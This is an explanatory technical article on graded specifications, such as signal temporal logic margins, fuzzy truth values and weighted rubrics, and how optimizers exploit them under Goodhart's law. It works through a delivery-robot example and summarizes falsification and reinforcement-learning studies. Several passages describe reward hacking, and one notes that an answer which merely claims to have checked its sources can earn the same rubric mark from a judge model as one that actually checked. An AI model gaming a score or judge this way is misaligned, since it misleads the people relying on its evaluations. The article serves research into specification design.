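# Goodhart's law and graded specifications: what happens when optimizers maximize degrees of satisfaction

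## What a graded specification is and how maximizing it can go wrong

A graded specification is a written requirement that evaluates to a number, its degree of satisfaction, instead of only true or false. If a delivery robot must stay 2 m from people, an ordinary check returns whether it did, while a graded check returns how far it was inside or outside the limit, such as 20 cm more than required or 10 cm short. Roboticists use these numbers to train and plan controllers, and machine-learning researchers use them to make neural networks satisfy logical constraints. Developers of language models use graded specifications called rubrics, which are checklists of criteria, usually weighted, that a second model (the judge) applies to an answer.

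In each of these fields, an optimizer maximizes the number as a proxy for what the designer wants. An optimizer here is any training algorithm or planner that searches for whatever scores highest. While the search is shallow, the score and the designer's aim tend to rise together. As the search deepens, it can find behavior that scores very well but that no designer would accept. How soon this happens depends partly on choices that seem minor, such as whether to combine three requirements by taking their lowest score or their average score.

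### A delivery robot with three requirements

Suppose that a delivery robot must stay at least 2 m from people, drive under 10 m/s, and arrive within 60 s. For each requirement the designer records a margin, the distance between what the robot did and the limit, with a minus sign if the robot broke the limit. Two runs give these figures:

| | Run A | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a person | 2.2 m (margin 0.2) | 1.9 m (margin -0.1) |
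| Top speed | 4 m/s (margin 6) | 2 m/s (margin 8) |
| Arrival | 50 s (margin 10) | 45 s (margin 15) |
| Smallest margin | 0.2 | -0.1 |
| Mean margin | 5.4 | 7.6 |

Run C takes a shorter route that brings the robot 10 cm inside a person's safety distance. The robot arrives sooner, even though it drives more slowly. A true/false check passes Run A and fails Run C, and scoring by the smallest margin gives the same result. The plain mean puts Run C well ahead because surpluses on speed and arrival make up for the failure on distance (called compensation). An optimizer that maximizes the mean will therefore move from Run A towards Run C, even when it is working correctly.

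The mean also adds metres to seconds, which has no physical sense, but a program will do the sum all the same.

### Why designers want a number at all

Although the mean can mislead like this and the true/false verdict got both runs right, one reason to give up the verdict is that it loses information. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that for the requirement x ≤ c, a yes/no answer doesn't distinguish a slight violation from a large one, or a marginal success from a comfortable one. That difference matters in physical systems, where every reading is noisy and every model is approximate. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example of two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below -10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units".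 One of them barely satisfies it, and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

The other answer is that margins help the optimizer search. Early in training the robot may pass within half a metre of people on every attempt. An adjustment that widens the gap to 1.5 m is progress, but the verdict stays false, so it gives the optimizer no sign of improvement. The margin does, because it rises from -1.5 to -0.5. For this reason, *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) describes margins as a general form of reward shaping, the practice of giving a learner intermediate rewards so that it converges faster. In a standard test problem, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach a hilltop at horizontal position 0.4. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) writes this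 task as "eventually x > 0.4". An attempt that gets as far as 0.1 scores -0.3 and one that gets only to -0.2 scores -0.6, so a search procedure can favour the first even though both fail.

Current work still bases rewards on the margin by which a run satisfies or violates its specification. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) join temporal formulas into a tree with operators such as "first this, then that", and compute the margin of the run so far at every time step. The reward at each step is mainly the change in that margin, with a penalty for safety violations. Summed over a run, the changes equal the final margin, apart from discounting and a constant set by the starting state. The learner therefore gets feedback throughout the run, but ultimately maximizes the margin on the whole task minus the penalty.

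Kapoor and colleagues also wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which a learner collects reward through behavior its designer did not want. Hand-written reward functions are prone to this, so the team proposed formal specifications as an alternative. Whether a specification avoids reward hacking or just introduces it at another point depends on how one converts the specification into a number.

### Three ways to compute the number

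**Fuzzy truth values.** A fuzzy truth value is a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The designer assigns one to each elementary statement and combines them with graded versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out the main families in one framework. For "and", product logic multiplies:

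value(a and b) = value(a) × value(b)

To score the statement "A and B", product logic multiplies the two values, Gödel logic takes the smaller one, and one version of "and" in Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1, with negative results set to 0. For statements that are 0.9 and 0.8 true, the results are 0.72, 0.8 and 0.7. All three rules agree with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1, but they can differ for values in between, where an optimizer spends most of its time.

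**Robustness margins.** Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on real-valued signals over time, such as "always within 60 seconds, the distance is at least 2 m". Its standard score, the robustness margin, is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. Fainekos and Pappas defined it for a closely related language, and Donzé and Maler restated it for STL. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards, writing ρ for the margin:

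| Part of the formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x - c |
| x ≤ c | c - x |
| not φ | -ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) |
| φ or ψ | max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)) |
| always φ, during a time window | the minimum of ρ(φ) over the window |
| eventually φ, during a time window | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the window |

Recent work still uses the same rules, for instance *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). The robot's score for "always at least 2 m from people" is its score at the worst moment of the run, so the table above shows only the closest approach. Joining requirements with "and" then gives the lowest of their scores.

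In STL the arrival requirement reads "eventually, within 60 s, the robot is at the door", and its ordinary margin is how far inside the delivery area the robot gets. Robots that reach the same spot at 50 s and at 59 s therefore receive equal scores. Donzé and Maler noticed this limitation and added time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. In Run A the robot arrives at 50 s. If it then waits at the door, any delay of less than 10 s would still meet the deadline, so its time robustness is the 10 s in the table.

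A margin also has a precise meaning, which a fuzzy value usually lacks. Fainekos and Pappas define the true robustness of a signal as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, and prove that the computed margin never exceeds that distance in size. If Run A has a margin of 0.2 on distance and speed, then any run whose distance and speed readings stay within 0.2 of Run A's at every moment also meets those two requirements. But the computed margin can be smaller than the true one. Take a signal that stays at 0 and the formula "always, either between -1 and 2, or between -2 and 1". The signal could move almost 2 units before breaking the formula, but each branch alone gives a margin of 1, so the computed margin is the maximum of the two, which is 1, half the true distance. The computed and true margins are equal for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always".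 The discrepancy comes from "or" and "eventually".

**Weighted sums.** The designer gives each requirement i a score sᵢ and a weight wᵢ and computes

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Engineers call the requirements soft constraints when a shortfall lowers the total without disqualifying the solution. A rubric for a language model has the same form, with sᵢ equal to 1 if the judge finds criterion i met and 0 if not. The sum can also combine margins. *Video2STL* (2026), a robot-learning method, scores several short STL formulas, divides each margin by a typical size for that formula, compresses the result into the range from -1 to 1, and averages. The rescaling is meant to stop formulas with naturally large margins from dominating the reward, the way the arrival time dominated the robot's mean.

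Fuzzy values and rubric totals have a maximum of 1, and an optimizer that reaches it has nothing left to gain. An STL margin has no built-in maximum, so an optimizer can keep raising it until it reaches the system's physical limits.

### Goodhart's law and strong optimization

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, usually in a shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) takes this wording as its starting point.

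The slogan is too strong, since many measures remain useful after becoming targets. Recent work tries to specify when they stop being useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) writes G for the goal, M for the proxy and ξ for the discrepancy, so that G = M + ξ. It models optimization as considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. There is no Goodhart effect if G rises to its maximum as m increases and the proxy stays informative throughout. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

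Which form applies depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. A very high score can come from a very good run or from a very large error in the score. If extreme errors are more common than extreme goodness, most runs at the top of the ranking will be there because of errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the results for a range of distributions. Optimization remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, then turns negative, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without limit. These results describe the limit of extreme selection, and applying them requires knowledge of a distribution that a designer seldom has. But they explain why good results under light optimization are weak evidence about heavy optimization.

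*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, and two of them bear directly on graded specifications. In the regressional kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so whoever selects the highest proxy value should expect to get less of the goal than the proxy suggests. In the extremal kind, which is worse, the search moves beyond the cases where the correlation held and into a region that behaves quite differently. Weak optimization may never reach that region, so the problem can go unnoticed.

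Strong optimization is search thorough enough to find behaviors that the specification's writer never considered. The definition is deliberately relative to the writer, so a planner that is weak against a specification that a team has revised for a year may be strong against one that somebody wrote in an afternoon. Strength also depends on how much computation is available. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, note that for robots with linear dynamics and linear predicates, an exact solver can find the trajectory with the highest margin, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of predicates and time steps. Faster gradient methods find only a local maximum. A specification may therefore seem safe partly because the optimizer is too weak to exploit it.

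*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots the true reward f(λ) of a policy trained on a proxy against the optimization pressure λ, which runs from 0 to 1. If f peaks at some λ* and then declines, the difference f(1) - f(λ*) measures the true reward lost to the excess pressure. If true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the difference is -0.3, and the proxy score alone would not reveal this loss.

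### Three gaps an optimizer can exploit

A high score can fail to reflect what the designer wanted for several separate reasons. The score may not match the formula, the formula may omit part of the designer's intention, and the measurements used to evaluate the formula may be wrong. These failures need different repairs. For example, a better rule for scoring "and" won't correct the measurements from a faulty camera.

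A score is sound if its sign always agrees with whether the formula is satisfied. Standard STL margins are sound except at zero. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive margin implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation, but a margin of exactly zero is compatible with either, since the signal is then on the boundary. The robot's mean margin is unsound because Run C scores 7.6 even though it violates the formula. Using the minimum avoids this but introduces masking, in which a change in one requirement's margin leaves the overall score unchanged because another requirement has the lowest margin.

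Smoothing a score can also make it unsound. Minimum and maximum have kinks that obstruct gradient methods, so engineers often replace them with smooth approximations. One common replacement for the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ is (1/k) ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)), which gets closer to the true maximum as k grows. Gilpin and colleagues point out that this expression overestimates the maximum, so a run can have a positive score and still fail. For example, if the robot stands 1 m outside the delivery area for a whole minute, sampled at 61 moments, the true margin for "eventually at the door" is -1. With k = 1, the smooth version gives ln(61) - 1, or about 3.1. With k = 10, it gives about -0.6, which has the correct sign.

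For fuzzy values, the designer must first decide what soundness means, because numbers between 0 and 1 have no change of sign to separate true from false. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) describes two options, splitting the interval into a true part and a false part or counting only absolute truth as true, and chooses the second. If the designer grades the distance rule as the fraction of the required 2 m that the robot kept, capped at 1, Run C is 0.95 true. It passes under a cutoff of 0.9 but fails if only absolute truth counts.

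Even a sound score can favor a policy that violates the formula more often when learning algorithms average it over many runs, as they do whenever chance plays a role. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this limit of their method. For example, one policy might always satisfy the task with a margin of 0.2, while another reaches a margin of 1 in nine runs out of ten and violates the task by 0.1 in the tenth. The first policy averages 0.2 and the second 0.89, so the optimizer selects the second, even though the score of each single run has the correct sign.

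The robot's formula omits part of what its author intended. It has no term for the parcel, so a robot that drops the parcel at the start, and drives faster for being lighter, can satisfy all three requirements with excellent margins. The formula also has no terms for flower beds, closed gates or cyclists. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the formula is true of these runs. The author probably overlooked these things because every run he or she had in mind was a robot carrying a parcel along a pavement.

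The gap can open when a formula moves from one use to another. Temporal behavior trees began as a tool for monitoring, and the original language has an operator that accepts up to n repetitions of a behavior. This operator suits a monitor that watches an existing system, but it is nearly worthless as a training target because a robot told to deliver up to five parcels can stop after one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner replaced it with an operator that demands a fixed number of repetitions, on the grounds that "up to" specifications are trivial to satisfy. The formula's logic was sound in both settings, but training added an optimizer that favors the easiest way to make the formula true. Formal specifications make requirements explicit and easier to inspect, but a person still has to think of those requirements, which is the main reservation about formal specifications as a cure for reward hacking.

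Every graded specification is calculated from elementary numbers that are assumed to be correct. Affeldt and colleagues formally define the value of an elementary statement as whatever number the variable holds. For the robot, that number comes from a camera and a program that estimates the distance to people. If the program misses someone standing behind a hedge, the calculated margin for the route past the hedge is large even though someone is there.

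One of the better arguments for margins is that they offer some protection against faulty readings. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a robot that aims to satisfy its constraints with a margin because its position is uncertain. A margin of 0.2 m absorbs any error in the measured distance smaller than 0.2 m. But the guarantee covers only errors of bounded size, and the error can be much larger when the camera never detects a person. Selection makes matters worse. Among a thousand candidate routes with noisy distance estimates, the top scorer is disproportionately likely to be one whose estimate was too high, which is regressional Goodhart in the sensor readings. A strong optimizer can even settle on places where the camera consistently fails.

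A judge applying a rubric has the same limitation as the camera. If the criterion is "the answer checks its sources", the judge typically sees only the text of the answer, so a confident claim to have checked them may earn the same mark as actually checking.

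## Scoring "all of these" by the worst part: masking and mismatched units

Most specifications join several requirements with "and". STL and Gödel logic score the combination by taking the minimum of the individual scores. This ranked Run A and Run C correctly, but it is less useful for guiding an optimizer, which has to improve several scores but gets information about only the lowest one at any time.

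### How one requirement masks the others

The table compares Run A with three variations that keep the same distance from people.

| | Distance | Speed | Arrival | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Slower, but earlier | 0.2 | 7 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Close to both limits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Closer to the speed limit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The slower, earlier run improves on Run A in two respects, but its score is the same. The score is also unchanged in the next variation, where the robot reaches 9.7 m/s and arrives with half a second to spare, which most operators would consider worse. Speed starts to reduce the score only at 9.9 m/s, when its margin becomes the lowest. The minimum has a slope of 1 in its lowest term and 0 in all the others, so a gradient method responds only to the lowest term.

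Losing surplus speed margin doesn't lower the score, so a strong optimizer will trade it for gains elsewhere. Suppose driving at 9.7 m/s lets the robot swing 1 cm wider around a pedestrian. The score rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so the optimizer gives up 5.7 m/s of speed margin for 1 cm of clearance.

An unsatisfiable requirement has a more drastic effect. If a street is so narrow that the robot can't stay more than 1.2 m from people, the distance margin is at best -0.8. A run that keeps 1.2 m away, drives at 4 m/s and arrives at 50 s scores -0.8. So does a run that keeps 1.2 m away, drives at 10.5 m/s and arrives at 60.7 s, although it breaks all three requirements instead of one. The optimizer therefore doesn't favor the better run, and a designer who reads only the score can't tell them apart. The same thing happens if somebody mistypes the required distance as 20 m instead of 2 m.

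Masking also occurs inside a single "always" requirement. A robot that passes ten people gets its distance score from the closest encounter, so it can pass the other nine at any greater distance without changing the score.

### What the minimum protects

The minimum is positive only if every margin is positive. Any run that meets all the requirements therefore outranks any run that breaks one, however far the second run exceeds the others. Run C could arrive in 10 s at walking pace and would still score -0.1. Designers usually want this for a requirement such as keeping away from pedestrians, and it is the main reason to accept masking.

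The protection applies to the boundary between passing and failing. Among runs that fail, the minimum measures only the size of the worst violation, not the number of violations. A run that misses all three limits by 0.09 therefore scores higher than Run C, which misses only one limit, by 0.1.

### The drowning effect in fuzzy decision-making

Richard Bellman and Lotfi Zadeh proposed the same rule for decisions in 1970. They gave each option a degree between 0 and 1 for every goal and constraint, scored the option by its lowest degree, and chose the option with the highest score. Researchers later applied this max-min rule to fuzzy constraint satisfaction, in which a solver assigns values to variables and each constraint returns a degree of satisfaction. In that field, masking is known as the "drowning effect", which Frisch, Hnich and colleagues (2018) describe in *Filtering Algorithms for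 the Multiset Ordering Constraint* as one poorly satisfied constraint drowning many highly satisfied ones.

In the 1990s Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Henri Prade studied two refinements, discrimin and leximin, that still put the worst score first but use the other scores to break ties. Take two options with these degrees for distance, speed and arrival:

P = (0.3, 0.9, 0.8)

Q = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5)

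The minimum is 0.3 for both options, so the max-min rule ranks them equally. Discrimin discards every requirement on which the two options have equal scores and compares the lowest remaining scores. Here it discards distance, compares 0.8 with 0.4, and chooses P. Leximin sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares the two lists position by position until they differ. The sorted lists are (0.3, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which first differ at the second position, so leximin also chooses P.

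The two rules can disagree when the low scores fall on different requirements. If P were (0.9, 0.3, 0.8), the options would not have equal scores on any requirement, so discrimin would discard nothing and they would tie at 0.3. Leximin compares scores regardless of which requirement they belong to, so it would still choose P.

A constraint solver can search for the leximin optimum by adding a constraint, each time it finds a solution, that the next one must rank higher in the leximin order. Frisch and colleagues give algorithms that enforce this constraint efficiently, in one case in time proportional to n log n for n scores. They also say that leximin finds the assignment that violates the fewest constraints. This is true if "violates" means a degree of exactly 0, because the list with fewer zeros ranks higher. It is not true for signed margins, where leximin ranks (-0.1, -0.1, -0.1), with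 three violations, above (-0.2, 5, 5), with one.

Leximin helps in the narrow street example. Both runs have a worst margin of -0.8, so leximin compares the next-lowest margins (6 against -0.7) and picks the run that breaks only one requirement. But exact ties are rare when margins are real numbers, and without a tie leximin gives the same answer as the minimum. For example, it prefers (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) to (0.30, 1, 1), and many designers would call that drowning too.

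Leximin is also difficult to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a number and not just a ranking, because no real-valued score reproduces the leximin order when margins vary continuously. Every possible value of the worst margin would need its own interval of numbers to hold the tie-breaks, and the number line cannot fit that many separate intervals. A designer can avoid this by rounding the margins to a few levels, but rounding loses some of the detail that made margins attractive.

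### Changing a unit changes the optimum

The minimum compares margins directly, so it depends on the units the designer chose. If clearance is in centimetres, Run A's margins become 20, 6 and 10, and its score is now the speed margin, 6. Run C's margins become -10, 8 and 15. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the score stays sound and violations still rank below successes.

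The ranking among successful runs does change with the unit. A run that keeps 2.1 m from people, drives at 3 m/s and arrives at 51 s has margins of 0.1, 7 and 9 when clearance is in metres, so it scores 0.1 and loses to Run A, which scores 0.2. In centimetres its clearance margin becomes 10, so it scores 7 and beats Run A, which now scores 6.

The choice of unit changes what an optimizer does. Leaving speed aside, suppose that, starting from Run A, each extra second of detour adds 10 cm of clearance. With clearance in metres, the distance margin is the lower of the two, so the optimizer lengthens the detour until both margins are about 1.1. The robot then stays 3.1 m from people and arrives at 58.9 s, barely on time. With clearance in centimetres, the arrival margin is lower, so the optimizer shortens the route until both are about 10.9. The robot then passes people at 2.11 m and arrives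 at 49.1 s. Both runs satisfy the formula, but the unit determines how much clearance counts the same as one second, and the designer probably never thought of the unit as a design choice.

### Measuring the damage through falsification

Researchers have studied this problem closely in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. For example, an engineer testing a car's control software looks for a sequence of throttle and brake commands that makes the simulated car exceed a limit. The search program simulates an input, computes the robustness margin, and adjusts the input to lower the margin, stopping when it is negative. This optimizer minimizes the margin rather than maximizing it, but masking deprives it of information in the same way. Success is easy to count because the program either finds a violation or does not.

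Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call the dependence on units the scale problem. Their example is the rule that whenever an engine turns at more than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be moving faster than 20 km/h. Equivalently, the rule requires that at every moment the engine speed is at most 4000 rpm or the car is faster than 20 km/h. The margin at each moment is the larger of 4000 - rpm and speed - 20. At 1000 rpm and 50 km/h these are 3000 and 30, so the margin is 3000 and the engine term masks the car's speed. If the engineer measures the engine in revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000 and the imbalance grows by a factor of 60. Many industrial specifications similarly require a countermeasure whenever a trigger occurs. Replacing maximum and minimum with sums and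 products, as an earlier tool did, doesn't remove the problem.

Their solution avoids combining the two numbers. It treats the two parts of the formula as slot machines in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payoffs. In each round the program picks one part, tries to lower that part's margin alone, and records a payoff called the hill-climbing gain:

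gain = (highest margin so far - latest margin) / highest margin so far

If the search has brought a part's margin down from 50 to 20, the gain is 0.6, the same as for a drop from 50,000 to 20,000, so the unit cancels. The program then favors the part with the higher average gain, plus a bonus for parts it has tried less often. Breaking either part is enough to break an "and", but an "or" breaks only when both parts are false at the same moment, so for "or" the program measures one part only at moments when the other is already false.

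Zhang and colleagues compared this with Breach, an established falsification tool, using the same underlying search algorithm for both. They tested simulated models of an automatic transmission, a fuel controller and a magnetic levitation system. To isolate the scale problem they took 15 specifications, multiplied one output of the model by different factors, and multiplied the limit in the formula to match, so that the meaning of each specification stayed the same. For the requirement "speed below 135 and engine below 4780 rpm", the tools found a violation in this many of 30 trials:

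| Factor applied to car speed | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1000 | 0 | 29 |

The collapse happens because the speed limit can be broken in this model but the engine limit cannot. When the factor is 0.01, the speed margin is almost always the lowest, so Breach works on the right requirement. When the factor is 10, the engine margin is often lower and hides the speed margin, as in the narrow street example, so the search keeps trying to break a limit that holds for every input.

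The same result counts against the most obvious repair, rescaling the signals to a similar size. Multiplying the speed by 10 roughly does this, making the limits 1350 and 4780. Over five versions of this specification, that rescaling reduced Breach's average from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. Giving two margins a similar size evidently doesn't make them equally useful to a search. The bandit method did better because it measures how much progress each part allows.

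The method succeeded in only 4 to 7 of 30 trials on the hardest version of a fuel-control requirement, depending on the scale, while Breach succeeded in 0 to 7. It handles only two parts at a time. It also relies on a tester being able to break "A and B" by working on A alone. Training a delivery robot is different because the robot has to meet all three requirements in the same run, and practice on arrival time alone may undo what it learned about distance.

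### Valued Booleans: an "and" that responds to every part

Another approach keeps a single combined number but changes the rule for computing it. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic in which every statement has a truth value and a non-negative number for how robustly it is true or false. A rule for "and" can then change the number without affecting the truth value, so all the paper's scores are sound by construction.

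They call a formula sensitive if a change in any elementary part changes the total, and use two hypothetical simulations to show why the minimum fails this test. In the first, a property holds with a margin of 3 for most of the run, but the margin dips to 1 at about 48 s. The second is the same except for another dip at 20 s. The second looks closer to failure, and a falsifier should rank it higher, but the minimum gives both the same score.

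Their additive "and" treats true statements like electrical resistors in parallel. If both statements are true with margins x and y, the result is

1 / (1/x + 1/y)

If exactly one statement is false, the result is false by that statement's amount. If both are false, the amounts add up. Run A's score is 1 / (1/0.2 + 1/6 + 1/10), or about 0.190. If the arrival margin improves from 10 to 20, the score rises to about 0.192. Improving a requirement that already has plenty of margin still raises the score, but only slightly. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this responsiveness to every part shadow-lifting.

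On the narrow street, the additive rule clearly separates the two runs, since one is false by 0.8 and the other by 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.0. Masking returns when exactly one requirement fails. Run C is false by 0.1 however large its surpluses on speed and arrival are, so they can't offset the violation, but the optimizer also gets no credit for increasing them.

The additive rule can hide a near miss. In another of the simulations, the early part of the run has a much higher margin, but the later dip goes almost to zero. The additive score rates this run as safer than the original because the long comfortable stretch cancels out the near miss. The minimum gets this case right. The additive rule also breaks the logical law that "p and p" means the same as "p". Writing a satisfied requirement twice halves its margin, so an engineer who accidentally duplicates a line changes the objective. Lidén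 Eddeland and colleagues conjecture that any rule that responds to every part must give up this law or depend on the order or grouping of the requirements. The additive score also still depends on the units, and Run A scores about 3.2 instead of 0.19 when clearance is in centimetres.

Their experiments compare the minimum, the additive rule and a baseline that returns only 100 for true and -100 for false. Each setting had 20 attempts of up to 1000 iterations. Four of the results show how much the outcome varies:

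| Specification | Minimum | Additive | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's gear in five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Signal converter, inputs within ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal converter, inputs within ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial switching system, threshold 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

In the gear test, the minimum found no more violations than a bare true/false verdict, while the additive rule found almost four times as many. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues attribute the additive rule's advantage to the extra information it carries about each of the five clauses. The converter, which turns analog signals into digital ones, has limits on three internal states. There the additive rule did better than the minimum at first, but worse when the permitted inputs were widened slightly. One of the three limits is far easier to break than the others, and they suggest that the additive rule dilutes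 the information about it. In the switching system, both graded scores led the search away from the violation, so an unguided search did best.

These results make it hard to recommend either rule in general, because the better choice depends on the system as well as the formula. An engineer who can only run simulations seldom knows in advance which case applies. Including the verdict-only baseline takes little work, though, and a team that does so will discover when its graded score doesn't help.

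### Rescaling each formula

Recent robot-learning methods still use minimum-based margins but add corrections. *Video2STL*, for example, divides each margin by a typical size. Suppose these sizes are 0.5 m, 5 m/s and 10 s for the delivery robot, and that the function tanh, which flattens large values towards 1 or -1, then compresses the results. Run A's margins become tanh(0.4), tanh(1.2) and tanh(1), or 0.38, 0.83 and 0.76. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the first typical size becomes 50 cm and the first term stays at 0.38.

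A choice of typical size now replaces the arbitrary choice of unit. *Video2STL* takes these sizes from data. It collects successful robot trajectories in advance, fits the thresholds, time limits and scales to 70% of them, and uses the other 30% to check that the formulas are compatible with successful behavior. This is more principled than accepting whatever unit the sensor reports, but it requires a robot that can already do the task at least sometimes. The scales may also suit early training poorly, because they come from successful runs and most early runs fail by large amounts. Tanh is almost flat far from the boundary, so a robot that is ten typical sizes short of its goal gets almost no extra reward for coming one size closer.

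Averaging the rescaled margins removes masking, but unlike the minimum, the average can be positive even when one part fails. With the sizes above, Run A averages 0.66 and Run C 0.54. This ranks the runs correctly, which the plain mean did not, but Run C still scores well above zero despite coming too close to a person.

On four manipulation tasks, the trained robots reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of attempts and were still there at the end in 67.0%. With the hand-written rewards supplied with the tasks, the figures were 81.5% and 59.5%. This comparison covers the whole method, which also generates the formulas from video and gives bonuses for completing stages, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the rescaling alone. Zhang and colleagues' failed rescaling is a reason to test that step separately.

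### Rewarding the progress of each part

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner keep the minimum and add a second source of reward. In their temporal behavior trees, a parallel node requires at least M of its children to succeed over the same period. Its score is the M-th largest of the children's margins, which is the minimum if all of them must succeed. Improving any child other than the one with that margin normally earns no reward.

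To fix this, they add up the current margins of all the children and multiply the sum by a constant λ to get Ψ. At each step the learner receives the change in Ψ on top of the reward for the overall margin. They set Ψ to zero at the last step, so without discounting, the changes always add up to minus the starting value of Ψ, whatever the robot does. Suppose Ψ starts at -5. If it climbs to 3, the learner gains 8 along the way and loses 3 at the final step, for a total of 5. In a worse run where Ψ climbs only to 1, the learner gains 6 and loses 1, which again totals 5.

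The learner therefore gets prompt feedback about every child, but the extra term doesn't change how runs rank by total reward. So a surplus on arrival can't raise the total reward of a run that comes too close to someone, a protection that *Video2STL* gives up. Mismatched units inside Ψ can still slow or distort learning, but they don't change which behavior is best. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also prove a bound on the probability of satisfying the specification that holds for any λ.

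For the same reason, the repair does not reduce masking at the optimum. A thorough optimizer still ranks Run A and the run at 9.7 m/s that arrives half a second before the deadline equally, because both have a final margin of 0.2 and the progress rewards cancel. The extra term helps a learner that would otherwise get stuck. A designer who cares about the difference between those two runs has to write it into the specification, for instance as a stricter speed limit.

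Their method also addresses masking during training. It first trains the policy on each child separately and combines the children only after enough have reached a threshold, so each requirement is trained for a time without being masked by another. Later, it can check which part of the tree most often has the lowest margin and return to that part for a while. The same breakdown shows a designer the margin for each part of the task, which would reveal the difference between the two runs on the narrow street.

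Each task was run with 20 random seeds. When the specification combined reaching a goal with avoiding hazards, the full method satisfied it in 85% of evaluation runs in a small grid world, compared with 74% for a learner trained on ordinary STL margins. In a continuous navigation task, the rates were 64% and 0%. Both approaches succeeded almost every time on simpler tasks that involved visiting places in order or repeatedly. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner attribute the gains on the combined tasks to the staged training, but these comparisons do not isolate the contribution of the progress term. They also acknowledge that the extra reward terms add constants to tune, which is part of the work a formal specification was supposed to save.

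## Scoring "all of these" by averages or smooth approximations

Engineers have proposed several replacements for the minimum that respond to more parts of a specification or have smoother slopes. In simple cases, these mostly pass the same runs as the minimum. They differ when several requirements fail together, or when a long time window contributes hundreds of nearly equal scores.

### Four replacement formulas

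Write a₁, …, aₘ for the margins of the parts. Log-sum-exp smoothing, already shown for the maximum, replaces the minimum by

-(1/k) ln(e^(-ka₁) + … + e^(-kaₘ))

The lowest margin produces the largest exponential and dominates the sum. With k = 1, Run A's margins of 0.2, 6 and 10 give 0.197.

The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) comes from Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. If every margin is positive, the score is

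((1 + a₁) × … × (1 + aₘ))^(1/m) - 1

If any margin is zero or negative, the score is the average of the violations, with satisfied parts counting as 0. This formula requires signals to be scaled to between -1 and 1, which in effect turns each margin into a fraction of its signal's full range. If the delivery robot's ranges are 10 m, 20 m/s and 100 s, Run A's margins become 0.02, 0.3 and 0.1, and its AGM score is 0.134. Run C has one violation of 0.01, so averaging over the three parts gives a score of about -0.003.

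Varnai and Dimarogonas use a weighted average. They measure how far each margin lies above the lowest one, relative to the size of the lowest:

gᵢ = (aᵢ - a_min) / |a_min|

Each part gets the weight e^(-νgᵢ), where ν is a constant set to 3. If all parts pass, the score is the weighted average of the margins. If any part fails, the operator replaces each margin with a_min × e^(-gᵢ) before averaging. These values are always negative, so a surplus on one part can't lift the average above zero. If the lowest margin is exactly zero, the score is zero. The margins don't need to be normalized, but mixed units still matter, because the ranking is only sure to stay the same if all the margins are rescaled by the same factor.

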